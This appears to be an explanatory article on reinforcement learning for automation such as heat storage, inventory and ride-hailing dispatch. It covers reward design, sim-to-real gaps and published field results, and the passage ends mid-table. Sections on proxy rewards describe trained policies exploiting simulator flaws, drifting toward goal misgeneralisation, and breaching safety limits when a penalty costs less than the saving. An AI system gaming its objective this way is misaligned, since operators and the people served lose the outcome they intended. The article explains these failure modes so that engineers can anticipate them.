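# Reinforcement learning for sequential decisions in deployed automation: reward design, sim-to-real transfer and unintended behaviour

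## How reinforcement learning works and where behaviour can depart from intent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error. At each step the program takes an action and receives a numerical reward, and training gradually favours actions that lead to a high total reward. Engineers use the method when one decision changes the choices available later, as in running a cooling plant, ordering stock, dispatching drivers or operating software. Unlike supervised learning, it does not need examples of right answers, but people have to write the reward and usually also build a simulator for the program to practise in. Both are stand-ins for what the operator cares about, and unintended behaviour often comes from one or the other.

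### A heat store as a sequential decision

Suppose a building with an electric heater and a hot-water tank needs 10 kWh of heat in each of two hours. The tank starts empty and can store 10 kWh. Electricity costs 10 cents per kWh in the first hour and 30 cents in the second. For simplicity, the example ignores heat losses and assumes that each kWh of electricity gives one kWh of heat. A controller that buys only what the building needs each hour spends €1 and then €3. A controller that buys 20 kWh in the first hour and stores half of it for the second spends €2 and then nothing. Filling the tank costs €1 more in the first hour but saves €2 overall.

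The field has a fixed vocabulary for this. The *state* is everything about the situation that bears on what happens next: here the charge in the tank, the price and the hour. An *observation* is the part of the state that reaches the controller through its sensors and data feeds. The *action* is the amount of heat to put into the tank or take out. A *transition* is the step from one state to the next, which may involve chance, since nobody knows tomorrow's prices exactly. The *reward* scores a single step, here as minus the money spent. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the system observes to an action. The *return* adds up the rewards over time, usually with later ones counted for less:

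G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. In the example, buying as needed has a return of −1 − 3γ and filling the tank has a return of −2, so filling is better only if γ is above one third. Kevin Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that discounting keeps an endless sum of rewards finite and puts more weight on early rewards. Its rule of thumb is that γ = 1 − 1/T corresponds to looking about T steps ahead. With hourly decisions, 0.9 covers about ten hours and 0.99 about four days. Choosing γ is part of specifying the task, because a tank that has to last through a cold weekend needs a longer horizon than one that covers an evening peak.

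A *value function* V(s) gives the return to expect, on average, from state s onwards under a given policy.

In symbols, the whole set-up is a *Markov decision process*, a tuple (S, A, P, R, γ). S is the set of states and A the set of actions, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and R(s, a) is the reward. The aim is a policy π with the highest expected return,

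J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ].

"Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on the path that led there. Whether this holds depends on what the modeller includes in the state. In *Optimality of Threshold Policies for Heat Storage Optimization* (2026), the charge of the hot-water tank is enough, because heat has one fixed buying price and one fixed selling price, and a policy that also used the tank's history could do no better. When prices vary, the state needs more variables. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Co-Design and Operation of Chiller and Thermal Energy Storage* (2026), it includes the store's charge, the cooling demand, the electricity price, the hour, the day and the electricity sources available at the time. If a tariff charges for the highest hourly load of the week, the state must also include the highest load so far that week.

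Real controllers rarely observe the full state. A single thermometer halfway up the tank, for example, does not measure how hot the water is at the top. The *partially observable* version of the process adds a set of observations Z and a sensor model O(z | s), the probability of reading z when the true state is s, so the tuple becomes (S, A, P, R, Z, O, γ). The best policy then chooses actions using a *belief*, a probability distribution over states that the controller updates from its past observations and actions. Exact solutions are infeasible for most sizeable problems, so engineers usually feed the network its last few observations or give it a memory that carries over from step to step.

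### How training improves a policy

Most practical methods either estimate values and derive the policy from them, or adjust the policy directly. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls these value-based methods and policy optimisation, respectively.

Q-learning is the standard value-based method. It estimates Q(s, a), the return to expect after taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on. After each step the algorithm compares its old estimate with the reward it has just received plus the discounted value of the best next action, and moves part of the way:

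Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ].

Suppose the estimate for "fill the empty tank at 10 cents" is −5. The controller fills the tank, pays €2, and reaches a state where the best action costs nothing. With a learning rate η of 0.5, the estimate moves from −5 to −3.5, and repeated visits bring it to −2. The policy takes the action with the highest Q, except for occasional random actions during training to try alternatives. Q-learning can reuse old data because the update works on any recorded step, no matter how the action was chosen. But the procedure may diverge when a neural network replaces the table of estimates.

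Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters directly, without going through Q. The policy gives each action a probability. The algorithm runs the policy for a while and estimates each action's *advantage*, meaning how much better the action turned out than the policy's average from that state. It then raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others. Several updates on one batch of data can push the policy far from the behaviour that produced the batch. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which addresses this problem by clipping. PPO computes the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, and its objective stops rewarding a favourable change once the ratio leaves a band, typically 0.8 to 1.2. For example, if an action had probability 0.30 and did well, raising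 its probability beyond 0.36 adds nothing to the objective. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, PPO with this band averaged 0.82, while the same objective without clipping averaged −0.39.

Either kind of method can miss an effect that arrives late. *When does deep reinforcement learning pay off in HVAC supervisory control?* (2026) simulates a chilled-water tank under a tariff with a demand charge, a fee based on the week's highest hourly power. The learned controller cost less to run than both hand-written rules it was compared with, mainly because it charged the tank at midday, when rooftop solar power lowers the price. But its weekly peak was 275 kW, compared with 279 kW for the plant without storage and 209 kW under a simple demand-limiting rule. A single hour of the week determined the fee, and in 100,000 training steps the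 controller did not learn to connect its earlier decisions with that hour. Training fell short of the optimum, which can happen even with a correct reward and simulator and is a different problem from behaviour that departs from intent.

### Simulator, logs or live plant

Those 100,000 steps would have taken more than eleven years in a real building at one decision an hour. At the same rate, the million steps that Schulman and colleagues used for each robot task would have taken 114 years. This delay is the plainest reason for training in a simulator. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, add that simulated experiments are safe and repeatable, and that modern simulators run thousands of robots at once. The drawback is the *reality gap*, the difference between the simulated and the real environment.

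Training from logs requires no simulator, but the logs show only the consequences of actions taken by the *logging policy*, the policy that controlled the building at the time. If the old controller never filled the tank above 70%, the logs contain no evidence about a full tank, and the algorithm has to extrapolate. Designers often penalise actions that differ from the recorded ones, a form of deliberate pessimism.

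Live training has no reality gap because the agent learns in the real environment, but it is slow, and every exploratory mistake costs money or leaves somebody without enough heat. An error in the reward persists in all three arrangements.

### Splitting the loss

Suppose the trained policy for the heat store has run for a week, with savings measured against the *baseline controller*, the timer it replaced. The *proxy reward*, which the programmers wrote, includes only the cost of the energy bought. The *intended objective* is to reduce the whole electricity bill, including a demand charge that the programmers left out. The policy saved €100 on energy in the simulator but €80 in the real building, because the real tank leaks heat overnight and the simulated one did not. It saved only €50 on the whole bill, because filling the tank at full power in the cheapest hour raised the demand charge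 by €30.

Return on the intended objective in reality = proxy return in simulation − loss to the simulator − loss to the reward

50 = 100 − (100 − 80) − (80 − 50) = 100 − 20 − 30

The equation holds for any policy because the 80 cancels. Its terms must share a common unit, so if the operator also cares about tenants' comfort, someone must first express the discomfort of a cold morning in that unit. Either loss can be negative, for instance if the real tank holds heat better than the simulated one. Aljalbout and colleagues define the *performance gap* as the absolute difference between one policy's return in simulation and in reality, but the sign matters here, so this section keeps it.

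The order of the two replacements also matters. If the engineers had first calculated the whole bill in the simulator and found a saving of 60, they could have attributed 40 to the reward and only 10 to the simulator, for the same total of 50. The advantage of replacing the simulator first is that it shows the reward error at its real-world size.

Separating the losses is useful because they need different fixes. A better model of the tank's heat losses doesn't add the missing demand charge to the bill. It may even increase the loss from that omission, because the policy becomes better at minimising the incomplete bill. Separating the losses also doesn't settle whether to keep the policy, since a saving of 50 is still better than the timer.

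*On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical result with much the same structure. It extends a line of bounds that began with the simulation lemma, a result on how one-step model errors add up over time. For policies trained entirely inside a learned model, it bounds the gap in return by one term for errors in the dynamics and a separate term for errors in the reward. The reward term is the largest error per step divided by 1 − γ, so at γ = 0.99 a mistake of 10 cents an hour can grow to €10. The proof assumes deterministic and suitably smooth dynamics. The bound held in all 525 test configurations, but the median gap was only about a sixty-fifth of it. The bound is therefore useful for understanding how errors build up, but a poor estimate of how large they are in a given plant.

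### Why optimisation makes both losses larger

Someone could choose a policy without looking at the reward or the simulator, such as a timer that fills the tank from two to five every morning. The simulator's estimate of the timer's performance would also be wrong, but there would be no particular reason for the error to be in the timer's favour. Training, however, selects a policy because it scores well, and an error in the policy's favour is one way to score well.

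Selection alone is enough to produce the effect. Suppose several candidate policies would each really save €80, and the simulator misjudges each one by €10, up or down with equal odds, so the errors average zero. If an engineer picks the higher-scoring of two candidates, its simulated saving is still €85 on average, and with ten candidates it is almost exactly €90. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (Muratore, Gienger and Peters, 2019) proves more generally that even when the errors in a simulator's parameters are unbiased, the best score found in simulation is on average at least as high as the best return attainable in reality. Statisticians call this the optimiser's curse, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates with a basketball team that drafts its players on height alone. The same arithmetic applies to a reward that misjudges some policies.

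It matters here that the errors are the same on every run. Timor and colleagues show that when zero-mean noise is drawn afresh on each run, the direction of a policy-gradient update is still correct on average, and more runs reduce the remaining scatter. They also show that averaging cannot remove a systematic bias in the reward.

Training steers the policy towards whatever behaviour scores well. In *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) point out that developers usually fit simulators for average accuracy, whereas a policy's return depends on the errors along the paths it takes. A simulator can be 99% accurate and still be wrong about one transition, which a policy can learn to visit repeatedly. If the simulated tank wrongly gains a little heat whenever it switches quickly between charging and draining, an ordinary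 controller will rarely trigger the flaw, but a trained one may switch all day. Dann and colleagues treat exploiting a simulator and exploiting a reward as one problem. The policy doesn't need any insight into the flaw, because according to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), repeatedly keeping whatever scores well can be enough to make a rare error common.

Besides making scores too optimistic, more training sometimes makes the real result worse. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) built many small artificial decision problems, paired each true reward with proxies at varying distances from it, and optimised the proxies increasingly hard. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. The pattern was common but far from inevitable, and results from random rewards on toy problems are weak evidence of how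 often it occurs in deployed systems.

Their explanation is geometric. A policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, and the environment limits which combinations of frequencies are possible. Early in training, changes that raise the proxy tend to raise the true return too. Once the policy reaches those limits, the remaining ways to raise the proxy may lower the true return. The same could happen with the heat store. Halfway through training, having moved its purchases into the cheap hours, the policy might save 70 on energy in the real building and add 5 to the demand charge, for a net saving of 65. To save 80 on energy, it has to concentrate its purchases in the cheapest hour, which adds 30 to the demand charge and reduces the net saving to 50.

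The harm from optimising a proxy reward depends on how large its rare errors are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that the problem is only weak when the proxy's errors follow a normal distribution. If extreme errors are common enough, with a heavier tail than the goal, higher scores among the top-scoring options go with worse results. A reward that misprices energy by a few per cent is probably a milder case than one that omits a cost that is nearly always zero but occasionally enormous, such as that of a burst pipe.

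A policy can also go wrong with a correct reward and an accurate simulator if training covered too few situations. For example, a policy trained only on periods when electricity was cheap at night may keep charging at night after solar power has moved the cheap hours to midday. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation* when the policy competently pursues a wrong goal that happened to match the right one during training.

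## Deciding whether to use reinforcement learning and framing the task

An operator who keeps an ordinary timer avoids both losses described in the previous section, because a timer has no reward to exploit and needs no simulator. Reinforcement learning is worth using only if its benefits outweigh those losses and the cost of building it. That depends on the problem, the available data and how well the existing controller performs. Engineers who choose the method must then frame the task by deciding what the policy observes, what it may change, how often it acts and how far into the future rewards count.

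### Conditions that favour the method

Reinforcement learning is worth considering only when today's action changes what is possible or profitable later. For instance, a shop that discounts every week teaches its customers to wait for the next discount. When decisions don't affect later ones, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) recommends a simpler method, such as a supervised forecast or a *contextual bandit*, which learns which action gives the best result in a given situation and ignores any effect on later decisions.

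Decisions should also be frequent, with results that arrive soon enough to learn from. A ride-hailing company makes tens of millions of matches a day, whereas a utility might choose three power station sites in a decade. Mistakes have to be tolerable too. Sending the wrong driver delays a passenger by a few minutes, but the damage from a ruptured pressure vessel can't be undone.

The policy also needs somewhere to train. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues, 2025) grades robot controllers from level 0, tested only in simulation, to level 5, a commercial product. The more mature controllers, at levels 3 and 4, were often trained in a simulator and moved straight to the robot. This works particularly well for walking and navigation, where the physics is fairly stable and easy to simulate. Success is much rarer for robots that interact with people, because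 accurate simulation and real trial and error are both prohibitively hard. Logs from the old controller can sometimes replace the simulator, preferably if they include the probability with which it chose each action. Rawat treats missing probabilities as a warning sign because they undermine both learning from the logs and testing a new policy on them.

Finally, the existing controller must leave room for improvement. Rawat advises firms to estimate, before they develop anything, how much long-run value it fails to capture. For the heat store, an engineer could use last year's prices and demand to calculate the cheapest possible schedule in hindsight, then compare its cost with the actual bill. If the bill under the timer was €10,000 and the cheapest schedule would have cost €9,700, no controller could have saved more than €300.

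### Rules, PID, model predictive control and forecasts

A fixed rule turns a few readings into an action. It takes little computation and is easy to audit, and some rules have decades of theory behind them. The classic rule in inventory management is the *base-stock* rule, which orders enough to bring total stock, including shipments on the way, up to a target. Rawat simulated a retailer and its supplier, a case where theory shows that a coordinated version of this rule is optimal. The optimal rule cost 6.61 per period, and a simpler version in which each site managed its own stock cost 9.84. A deep Q-network, which is Q-learning with a neural network, still cost 211 after 500 steps of training. Ordering the average of past demand cost half as much. Five hundred steps is very little training for such a network, so the result doesn't show how well it could do with more. But a business that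 ordered once a day would need more than a year to collect that much experience.

A proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller holds a measurement at a target, or *setpoint*. It adjusts a valve or motor according to the present error e, the accumulated error and the latest change in the error:

u = K₁e + K₂Σe + K₃Δe.

Engineers tune a PID controller's three constants and need no forecast. This is usually enough to keep water at 60°C, but it doesn't help decide whether 60°C is the right target tonight, given tomorrow's electricity prices.

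Model predictive control (MPC) can make that decision. It uses an explicit model of the plant to plan the next several hours, carries out the first action, and then plans again with new readings. Engineers can write limits on temperature or power directly into the plan, but MPC requires an adequate model, forecasts, and an optimisation problem small enough to solve before the next decision is due.

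*Optimal Control of District Cooling Energy Plant with Reinforcement Learning and MPC* (Guo, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2023) compared reinforcement learning with model predictive control (MPC) on a simulated plant with several chillers, a cooling tower and a tank of chilled water. Both cut electricity costs by about 17% relative to a rule-based controller. The learned policy needed almost no computation in operation, whereas MPC had to solve a nonlinear optimisation problem at each step, but the learned policy switched chillers on and off more often. MPC was also given error-free forecasts, so its savings would probably be smaller in a real plant. Guo and colleagues add that when a reinforcement learning design performs badly, there is no principled way to tell which design choice to change. For a single plant with a usable model, MPC therefore looks like the safer first attempt. Reinforcement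 learning becomes more attractive when the optimisation is too slow to run live, or when one trained policy can serve thousands of similar units.

The remaining alternative is to forecast the uncertain quantity and pass the forecast to an optimiser. Rawat considers this sufficient when the actions do not affect the quantity being forecast. Weather forecasts meet this condition because the level of the tank does not affect the weather. But where a dispatcher sends drivers now affects how many will be free in a district an hour from now, so a forecast made separately from those decisions can be wrong.

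The boundary is less clear in practice. Ordering stock has little effect on how much customers want to buy, and Alibaba used to forecast demand and then compute orders for a significant part of its range. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless reports a gain from a new reinforcement learning system that replaced this approach and some older learned policies. Upkeep is a drawback, since Alibaba's earlier learned policies needed a dedicated team of algorithm scientists, while engineers with one or two scientists could maintain the forecasting system. The new system reduces that burden by using one model for all products instead of a separate model for each product group.

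### Two checks for a sequential problem

Horizon, Facebook's open-source platform for reinforcement learning on large logs, includes a tool for screening a proposed task before anyone trains a policy on it. Gauci, Conti and colleagues (2018), in *Horizon*, explain that a badly framed problem can waste engineers' time on debugging and tuning the wrong things, and can make the live service worse. The tool fits a neural network that predicts the next state and the reward from the current state and action. It then sets one feature at a time to its average and measures how much the prediction error grows. A large increase means the feature matters.

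Engineers should first check whether the current state and action help predict the next state. If no state feature helps predict it, the problem is not sequential. If the action doesn't help, it has no influence on the next state, and the engineers should reconsider which actions are available to the agent.

The second check is whether at least one state feature both responds to the actions and helps to predict the reward. Suppose an app logs the weather and the number of messages each person has received this week. Rain may predict whether people open a message, but sending messages doesn't affect the weather. The weekly count does respond to sending, so it passes if people who have received many messages are less likely to open the next one. If no feature passes, the system only needs to estimate the immediate reward of each action, which a bandit algorithm can do.

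Facebook used reinforcement learning to decide whether to send or drop each push notification. Its existing supervised models predicted clicks and meaningful interactions but missed effects that appeared long after the decision. Gauci and colleagues report that a deep Q-network significantly improved activity and meaningful interactions, though they give no figure. In the live test, it initially performed as well as the old system, then outperformed it as it retrained each day on data from its own decisions.

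Gauci and colleagues describe the checks as heuristics that will not catch every badly framed problem. The checks can also reject a good one. In the heat store, the only feature that responds to the action is the tank's charge. But the price, the building's demand and the heat put in or taken out are enough to calculate the hour's bill, so the second check would fail, even though filling the tank now makes a saving possible later. The charge matters because an empty tank cannot supply heat, and the check does not cover effects on which actions are available. A failed check is therefore a reason to re-examine the problem before dropping it.

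### The field record

Field applications of reinforcement learning outside games, robotics and language models are rare, and Rawat finds that few have adequate documentation. Four organisations provide most of the evidence here. Alibaba uses DeepStock to order stock for its shopping platform Tmall, and by October 2025 the system covered all of the more than one million product-warehouse pairs Alibaba manages there. *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues, 2022) describes how DiDi, a ride-hailing company, uses learned values to match drivers with passengers. China Lodging Group, a budget hotel chain, tried reinforcement learning on room discounts in 2015.

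The fourth is Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of industrial control systems. Its algorithm runs at a chemical plant owned by ENEOS Materials and, according to Yokogawa (2025), at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The results for both plants are the company's own figures. Those for Fadhili come from *AI agency*, an article in the trade magazine Engineer Live that calls them preliminary.

| Deployment | What the learner controlled | Comparison | Result |
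|---|---|---|---|
| DeepStock pilot, July 2024 (Xie and colleagues) | Orders for 10% of international products | Change relative to the other 90% | Stockout rate down 0.83 points; stock held for 9.53 fewer days |
| DeepStock rollout, April 2025 (Xie and colleagues) | Orders for all international and 87% of domestic products | Simulation of the previous policies in the same month | Stock held for 1 day less (international) and 2 days less (domestic); no distinguishable change in stockouts |
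| DiDi dispatch (Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues; details in Rawat) | Value of each location, used in matching | Two weeks in five cities, alternating with the control every three hours | Driver income up 1.342% |
| Five Shanghai hotels, March to June 2015 (Rawat) | Average room discount | Weighted combinations of 271 other Shanghai hotels | Revenue per available room up 11.80% |
| ENEOS Materials chemical plant (company statement, Yokogawa) | Direct control of plant operations | Conventional manual control | Steam use and CO₂ emissions down 40% |
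| Fadhili gas plant (company figures, Engineer Live) | Removal of acid gases | None described | Amine and steam use down 10–15%; power use down about 5% |

The two DeepStock rows show how much the choice of test cases matters. Alibaba picked the pilot products because they had inventory problems, and some would probably have improved anyway. The gain was more than nine days in the pilot but one or two days across the whole range. It was larger for domestic products, partly because their previous algorithm was cruder. Alibaba estimates that the rollout freed 350 million renminbi of stock, which saves about 13.3 million a year in capital costs.

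DiDi's 1.342% is an average weighted by the number of calls. Income rose by 1.98% and 1.26% in the two busiest cities and changed by +0.28%, +0.15% and −0.74% in the other three. The unweighted average gain is 0.58%. A later comparison with control cities put the effect of the full rollout at 5.3%, but on a business metric DiDi has not named.

The hotel pilot was small, but its 11.80% revenue gain is well above the one or two per cent that Rawat gives as typical over a strong existing system. The revenue gain was statistically significant, but the separate increases in room rates (5.93%) and occupancy (5.15%) were not. The hotels were chosen at random from ten candidates, which makes it less likely that the chain picked promising ones.

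The 40% reduction at ENEOS Materials is relative to manual control, so it doesn't show how the algorithm would compare with well-tuned PID or MPC. Yokogawa, which sells the technology, calls its use at the plant the world's first formal adoption of reinforcement learning for direct control. The company launched it as a service for small controllers installed near the equipment (Yokogawa, 2023), and Yokogawa (2025) describes its use with CENTUM VP, the company's main plant control system. In November 2026, Yokogawa's *Recent News* announced a new version, CENTUM R7.02, "with AI Control and AI Estimation". The headline does not name the method, so the release is only weak evidence that reinforcement learning has become a standard part of the product.

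All these accounts come from organisations with a success to report, so they show that reinforcement learning can work in production, but not how often projects fail.

### One component inside a trusted system

In most of these cases the learner fills one narrow role and established software does the rest. At DiDi, an optimiser pairs drivers with passengers every two seconds by choosing the set of pairs with the highest total score. The learner supplies V(s), the income that a driver at location s can expect over the rest of the day. Leaving out some weights and penalties, a trip from s to s′ scores

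fare + γV(s′) − V(s).

Suppose a driver is in a district worth 30 and there is no discounting. A trip that pays 12 and ends in a suburb worth 18 scores 12 + 18 − 30 = 0. A trip that pays 9 and ends in the centre, worth 28, scores 9 + 28 − 30 = 7. The optimiser will favour the lower-paying trip because it ends in a more valuable area.

The hotel system divides the work similarly. The learner recommends an average discount of 10, 20 or 30%, and a linear program then allocates rooms among five types of booking, such as members and travel agencies, without exceeding that average. Managers already thought in terms of an average discount, so they could understand the recommendation. Rawat describes the same pattern in commercial cooling, where the learner recommends setpoints, and at Meta, where it tunes the constants of an existing bidding formula. Even Facebook's notification policy had a PID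 controller that adjusted its threshold to keep the share of notifications sent close to the old system's.

DeepStock is a partial exception. Its network decides the full order for every product, but it does so through a formula from inventory theory. The algorithm at ENEOS Materials controls the plant directly. The Fadhili project kept more of the old system. According to Engineer Live, the engineers trained the agents in a simulator, introduced them section by section, and connected them to the existing control system so that its safety interlocks still worked. Yokogawa presents its algorithm as a complement to manual control, PID and advanced process control.

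A narrow role limits the damage a bad policy can do and makes its effect easier to measure. It also limits the gain, which may be one reason so many of the results are around one per cent.

### What the policy observes

The policy needs the readings that affect what happens next, as long as they are available when it has to act. DeepStock observes the stock on hand and the shipments due on each coming day, plus information such as forecasts, promotions and delivery times. Alibaba typically reviews a product every four or seven days, and deliveries take five or seven days. If the policy could not see shipments on the way, it might order the same goods again before the first delivery arrived.

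The observations should also include outside conditions. Guo and colleagues included weather and electricity prices because a controller without them would probably work well only under the conditions it was trained on. Their policy received the current price and an average of recent prices, but no price forecast.

Adding observations can make a system worse. An earlier DiDi system estimated a location's value with a neural network that also used contextual information, and the network was hard to query fast enough for live matching. The system that Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues describe uses a table with one value per location and updates it continually as demand changes. The table cannot anticipate the effect of rain, but it can adjust once rain has changed the pattern of trips. Gauci and colleagues suggest dropping any feature that predicts neither the next state nor the reward, since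 it only adds noise.

Some information arrives too late to use. Drivers and passengers sometimes cancel a proposed trip, but reporting every outcome back to the learner in real time would have taken more communication than DiDi's systems could handle. The system therefore updates its values at the moment of matching, using a predicted probability p that the trip will go ahead:

target = p × [fare + γV(s′)] + (1 − p) × γV(s).

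For the trip to the centre, with p = 0.8 and no discounting, the target is 0.8 × 37 + 0.2 × 30 = 35.6. The value of the starting district then moves part of the way from 30 towards 35.6. This method avoids the delay but depends on a second model, whose errors in predicting cancellations will carry over into the location values.

### Which actions it may take

In a plant, the main choice is whether the policy operates the equipment directly or adjusts the setpoints of existing controllers. Yokogawa's *AI Control Learning Service* offers both. If the policy adjusts setpoints, a PID loop still moves the valve, so a poor decision gives the loop a wrong target but doesn't make the valve move erratically. Direct control allows faster and better coordinated responses, but the policy has to do everything the PID loop did. Tang and colleagues distinguish a similar range of options in robotics, from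 commands to individual motors, to commands for movements such as where to place a hand, to longer routines.

Guo and colleagues had their policy set five commands: three water flows, one air flow and the number of chillers running. Each had fixed limits, and simple feedback loops held the flows at the values the policy set. Several earlier studies had left part of the plant to other controllers. Controlling all five lets the policy trade off more airflow in the cooling tower against less work for the chillers, for example, but it also makes the search larger. The extra switching of chillers suggests that this freedom can also lead to behaviour that wears out equipment.

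How the policy expresses its action can matter as much as what it controls. The obvious design for ordering stock is a network that outputs a quantity. DeepStock's network outputs a target for total stock instead, and a formula works out the order:

order = max(target − stock on hand and on the way, 0).

If the target is 500 units, with 320 on hand and 100 on the way, the order is 80. With 450 on hand and the same 100 on the way, the order is zero. The network no longer has to learn to order nothing when there is enough stock. DeepStock also calculates the target from recent sales and demand forecasts, and the network sets the weight of each. The same network can therefore handle a product that sells 10 units a week and one that sells 10,000.

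Xie and colleagues tested the design on 5,000 products from a later period than the training data. With the same learning algorithm, a network that output plain quantities was out of stock on a larger share of days (by 10.1 percentage points) and held stock for 6.1 days longer than a network with both changes. Each version had only ten rounds of tuning, at about 24 hours a round, so a longer search might have narrowed the gap, but few companies can run a much longer search at that scale. The formula rules out hardly any behaviour, because the network could in principle learn to undo it. It mainly makes sensible orders easier to find. In small synthetic experiments by Xie and colleagues, it also kept stock within a narrower range during training, so each situation came up more often and the algorithm's value estimates settled faster.

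### How often to act

The time step should be short enough to respond to events but long enough for an action to have a measurable effect. DiDi matches every two seconds because passengers are waiting, but updates its location values only every ten. The commercial cooling system acts every five minutes. Alibaba's advertising system acts hourly because conditions at individual auctions are noisy and don't repeat from day to day.

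Time steps do not have to be equal in length. Hotel bookings open 90 days before the stay, but about 70% arrive in the last three days. The hotel pilot therefore divided the 90 days into ten periods with roughly a tenth of the bookings each, which became shorter as the stay approached. With equal nine-day periods, most of the bookings would have fallen into the last one, leaving almost no chance to react.

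When an action takes time to have an effect, the designers also have to decide which costs to assign to it. An order that Alibaba places today cannot affect stock levels until it arrives a week later. DeepStock therefore assigns each order the cost of holding stock from when it arrives until the next order does. If it used the holding cost on the day of ordering, it would judge each decision by the results of earlier ones.

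### The horizon and the discount factor

Some tasks have a natural end. A hotel room can't earn revenue for a night that has passed, so the hotel pilot added up revenue without discounting. The commercial cooling system also used a fixed horizon without a discount factor, because facility managers found it easier to understand.

A fixed horizon can cause problems when the task continues beyond it. If the policy for the heat store trains on separate days that end at midnight, heat left in the tank adds nothing to the return, and the policy will learn to run the tank empty. The designers can give the leftover heat a value or train on longer periods.

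For continuing tasks the usual tool is the discount factor, and its effect depends on the time step. At one decision every three minutes, a day has 480 steps. The weight of a reward one day away is then

0.99⁴⁸⁰ ≈ 0.008 and 0.999⁴⁸⁰ ≈ 0.62.

If an agent acts every three minutes, a reward one day away keeps 0.8% of its weight with a discount factor of 0.99 and 62% with a discount factor of 0.999. This small change in the discount factor therefore greatly changes the task.

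If the heat store's prices of 10 and 30 cents per kWh are instead twelve hours, or 240 steps, apart, a discount factor of 0.99 reduces the value of the later saving to 30 × 0.99²⁴⁰ ≈ 2.7 cents. This is less than the 10 cents that the electricity costs now, so the best policy leaves the tank empty. With a discount factor of 0.999, the saving is worth about 23.6 cents, and filling the tank is clearly worthwhile. An operator who saw the empty tank might blame the training or the simulator, even though the policy would be doing what its objective rewards.

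The same mistake can enter when someone changes the time step and leaves the discount factor alone. With hourly decisions, 0.99 keeps 79% of a reward's weight after a day. To preserve that at three-minute steps, the designers have to take the twentieth root, because there are twenty such steps in an hour:

0.99^(1/20) ≈ 0.9995.

Meta's bidding controller, which acts every minute, uses 0.9998 and so keeps about 75% after a day.

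With a discount factor very close to 1, the return includes many more later rewards, most of which have little to do with the action in question, so the algorithm needs more data to pick out the action's own effect. A reasonable way to choose the factor is to start from the longest delay that matters and decide what share of its weight a reward should keep after that delay. If the delay is n steps and the share is w, the discount factor is w^(1/n). For a tank that has to carry heat through a two-day cold spell, with decisions every three minutes and half the weight kept at the end, n is 960 and the factor is about 0.9993.

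## Writing the reward

Engineers write the reward after deciding what the policy observes, what it controls and how far ahead it looks. Beginners get little help with writing it. The standard textbook, by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, has only four paragraphs on designing a reward when no performance measure exists yet, according to *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021). The textbook's main advice is to reward what the system should achieve and leave the method to the training.

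### From outcomes to a single number

In the lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox outlines a procedure for writing a reward but warns that the field has no established best practice. Designers start with the smallest set of outcomes that separates success from failure and combine them in a weighted sum. They adjust the weights until the reward's ranking of outcomes matches people's, then evaluate the result. They may return to an earlier step at any point.

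For the heat store, the outcomes might be the energy bill, the demand charge, the tenants' discomfort and wear on the heater. "Charge the tank at night" doesn't belong on the list, because it is only a guess about how to save money.

Each outcome needs a measurement that the system can take at every step and that adds up to the right total. The energy bill is easy. The demand charge depends on the highest hourly load of the week, but the designers can charge for each new peak as it happens:

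demand cost this hour = rate × max(load − highest load so far this week, 0).

If the load first reaches 150 kW, later 200 kW and finally 230 kW, the penalties are for 150 kW, then another 50 and another 30, which add up to the 230 kW on the bill. Discomfort could be the number of degrees below 20°C in each occupied flat, added up over the hours.

A measurement can look sensible and still be wrong. Knox and colleagues consider scoring a self-driving car by the share of its route that it completes. A car that always stops halfway would score the same as one that finishes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off, although most passengers would much prefer the second. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found driving rewards that measure progress by speed or distance travelled, so a car earns them even while driving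 away from its destination. Distance along the planned route is a better measure. They also note that some rewards use collision damage, which a simulator can report but a real car can hardly calculate. Speed at impact is more practical.

The weights are exchange rates. In euros, the reward for the heat store could be

r = −(energy cost + demand cost + w₁ × degree-hours + w₂ × heater starts).

If a heater costs €3,000 and lasts for 30,000 starts, w₂ is 10 cents. To set w₁, the designers can ask what the operator would pay to spare a flat an hour at one degree too cold, say €1. Knox and colleagues suggest pricing outcomes in money for driving too, where even the risk of death has an official price. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation used $11.6 million per statistical life. Designers who avoid such questions still set an exchange rate, because any set of weights implies one. DeepStock,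 for example, has to weigh stockouts against stock held.

If the tank's pressure must stay below 6 bar and the reward only deducts €50 per breach, a well-trained policy will breach the limit whenever doing so saves more than €50. Limits like this should instead be enforced through constrained training or a safety filter, a component that blocks actions that could breach them.

The last step is to check the reward against ranked examples. People are bad at giving consistent scores to whole weeks of operation, but they can often tell which of two weeks was better. Suppose the operator compares these two, with no difference in heater starts:

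| Week | Energy | Demand charge | Degree-hours too cold | Return at w₁ = €1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm throughout | €100 | €50 | 0 | −150 |
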